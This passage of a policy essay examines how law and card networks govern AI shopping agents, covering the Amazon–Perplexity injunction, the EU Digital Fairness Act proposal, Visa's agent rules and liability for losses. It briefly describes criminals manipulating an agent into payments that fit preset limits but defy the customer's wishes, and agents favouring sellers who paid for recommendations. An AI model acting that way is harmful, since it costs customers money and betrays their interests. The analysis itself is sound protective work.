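The best-known court case about shopping agents is about access to a shop rather than payment. Amazon's public dispute with the AI company Perplexity began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can buy from Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon argued that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site.

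The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI agent on 4 August. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning that, on the evidence so far, the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

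In Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court has ruled only on a temporary ban, and the main case continues. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents.

The ruling helps customers who want to choose their own agent, but its logic could hurt them in a payment dispute. If an agent's visit to a website is legally the user's visit, a bank will want to argue that the agent's payment is the user's payment. The court didn't decide whether it is. That question falls under payment law, which has its own tests of authority and consent, separate from the issue in hacking law of who entered a computer system.

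### What regulators have proposed

American regulators have mostly chosen to wait. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. The UK Treasury consulted from July to October on whether payment rules need to change for agents. It had not published a response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

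The European Commission has gone furthest with its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. When customers first use a shopping agent, they would have to choose whether it asks them to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If a merchant had paid the agent's provider to suggest a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the customer had chosen. The provider would also have to send the customer a lasting record of the choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

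The proposal has no exemption like the human intervention test in medicine, so it covers shopping agents even if a person approves every purchase. That is sensible, because a shopper who taps "confirm" may not notice that the agent favoured a seller who paid for the recommendation.

The proposal wouldn't settle who bears the $900 loss, because its rules on agents exclude financial services. It is also some way from becoming law, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text. That text would apply 12 months after entering into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls that a short time for companies to redesign their websites and apps.

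### Card networks first, statutes later

Card networks will probably set the limits on agents' payments, and decide who bears many of the losses, before legislatures do. In medicine, transport and trading, rules tended to come from bodies that already had authority over the activity. Visa and Mastercard have that authority by contract, because any bank, merchant or agent company that uses their networks must accept their rules. FBT Gibbons also expects private systems to shape disputes long before courts or legislatures resolve them.

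Visa's October 2026 rules require a company that provides an AI agent to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before it stores a card. The cardholder's instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set. The company must keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify the company. Like a regulator's licence, these rules set limits, require records and allow permission to be withdrawn.

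The same rules make the cardholder responsible for any action an agent company takes. This suits banks and merchants, which is a good reason not to let the networks alone decide who is liable. In the United States, these rules can't override the 1978 Act. Benton explains that a bank can't use a contract to make a consumer pay more for an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. But if the law treats an agent's payment as authorized, that protection doesn't apply.

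The networks could also protect customers more than the law requires. They already generally promise that US debit card customers will pay nothing for unauthorized purchases, although the law would let banks charge them. A similar promise covering agents' mistakes might persuade hesitant shoppers to use agents.

The prediction about statutes is less certain. Congress passed the 1978 Act nine years after the first American cash machine, but the EU could finish its new law much sooner. The CFPB could also settle the question for US debit cards by issuing guidance, without waiting for Congress. The prediction fits cards best. An agent can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar, and some of those payments have no card network to refuse or reverse them.

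### Many small payments

A limit on each payment would not have protected the customer if the fake shop had asked for five payments of $180 instead of one of $900. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* warns that criminals can manipulate an agent into making payments that follow the preset rules but go against the customer's wishes. A cap on total spending would work much better. With a $200 cap, the agent would have had only $20 left after buying the first coffee machine. But if the customer had given it three cards, each with its own $200 cap, it could have spent $600 without any one bank seeing the total.

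Keeping a running total for each customer doesn't help when many agents make the same mistake. If 50,000 customers use the same agent and each loses $180 to the same fake shop, the total is $9 million, although every payment was within its limit. Freshfields warns that agents' speed and scale could expose payment companies to significant losses if they had to refund such payments. The £85,000 cap in the UK rules wouldn't prevent this because it applies to each claim, not the total.

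A payment network can more easily notice 50,000 agents suddenly paying an unknown shop than any one bank can. It could cap what a new seller receives from agents in a day, or have the seller's payment company hold the money until customers have had time to complain. Both safeguards require the network to know which payments come from agents, and in late 2026 Mastercard was still testing a score that estimates whether a payment came from one.
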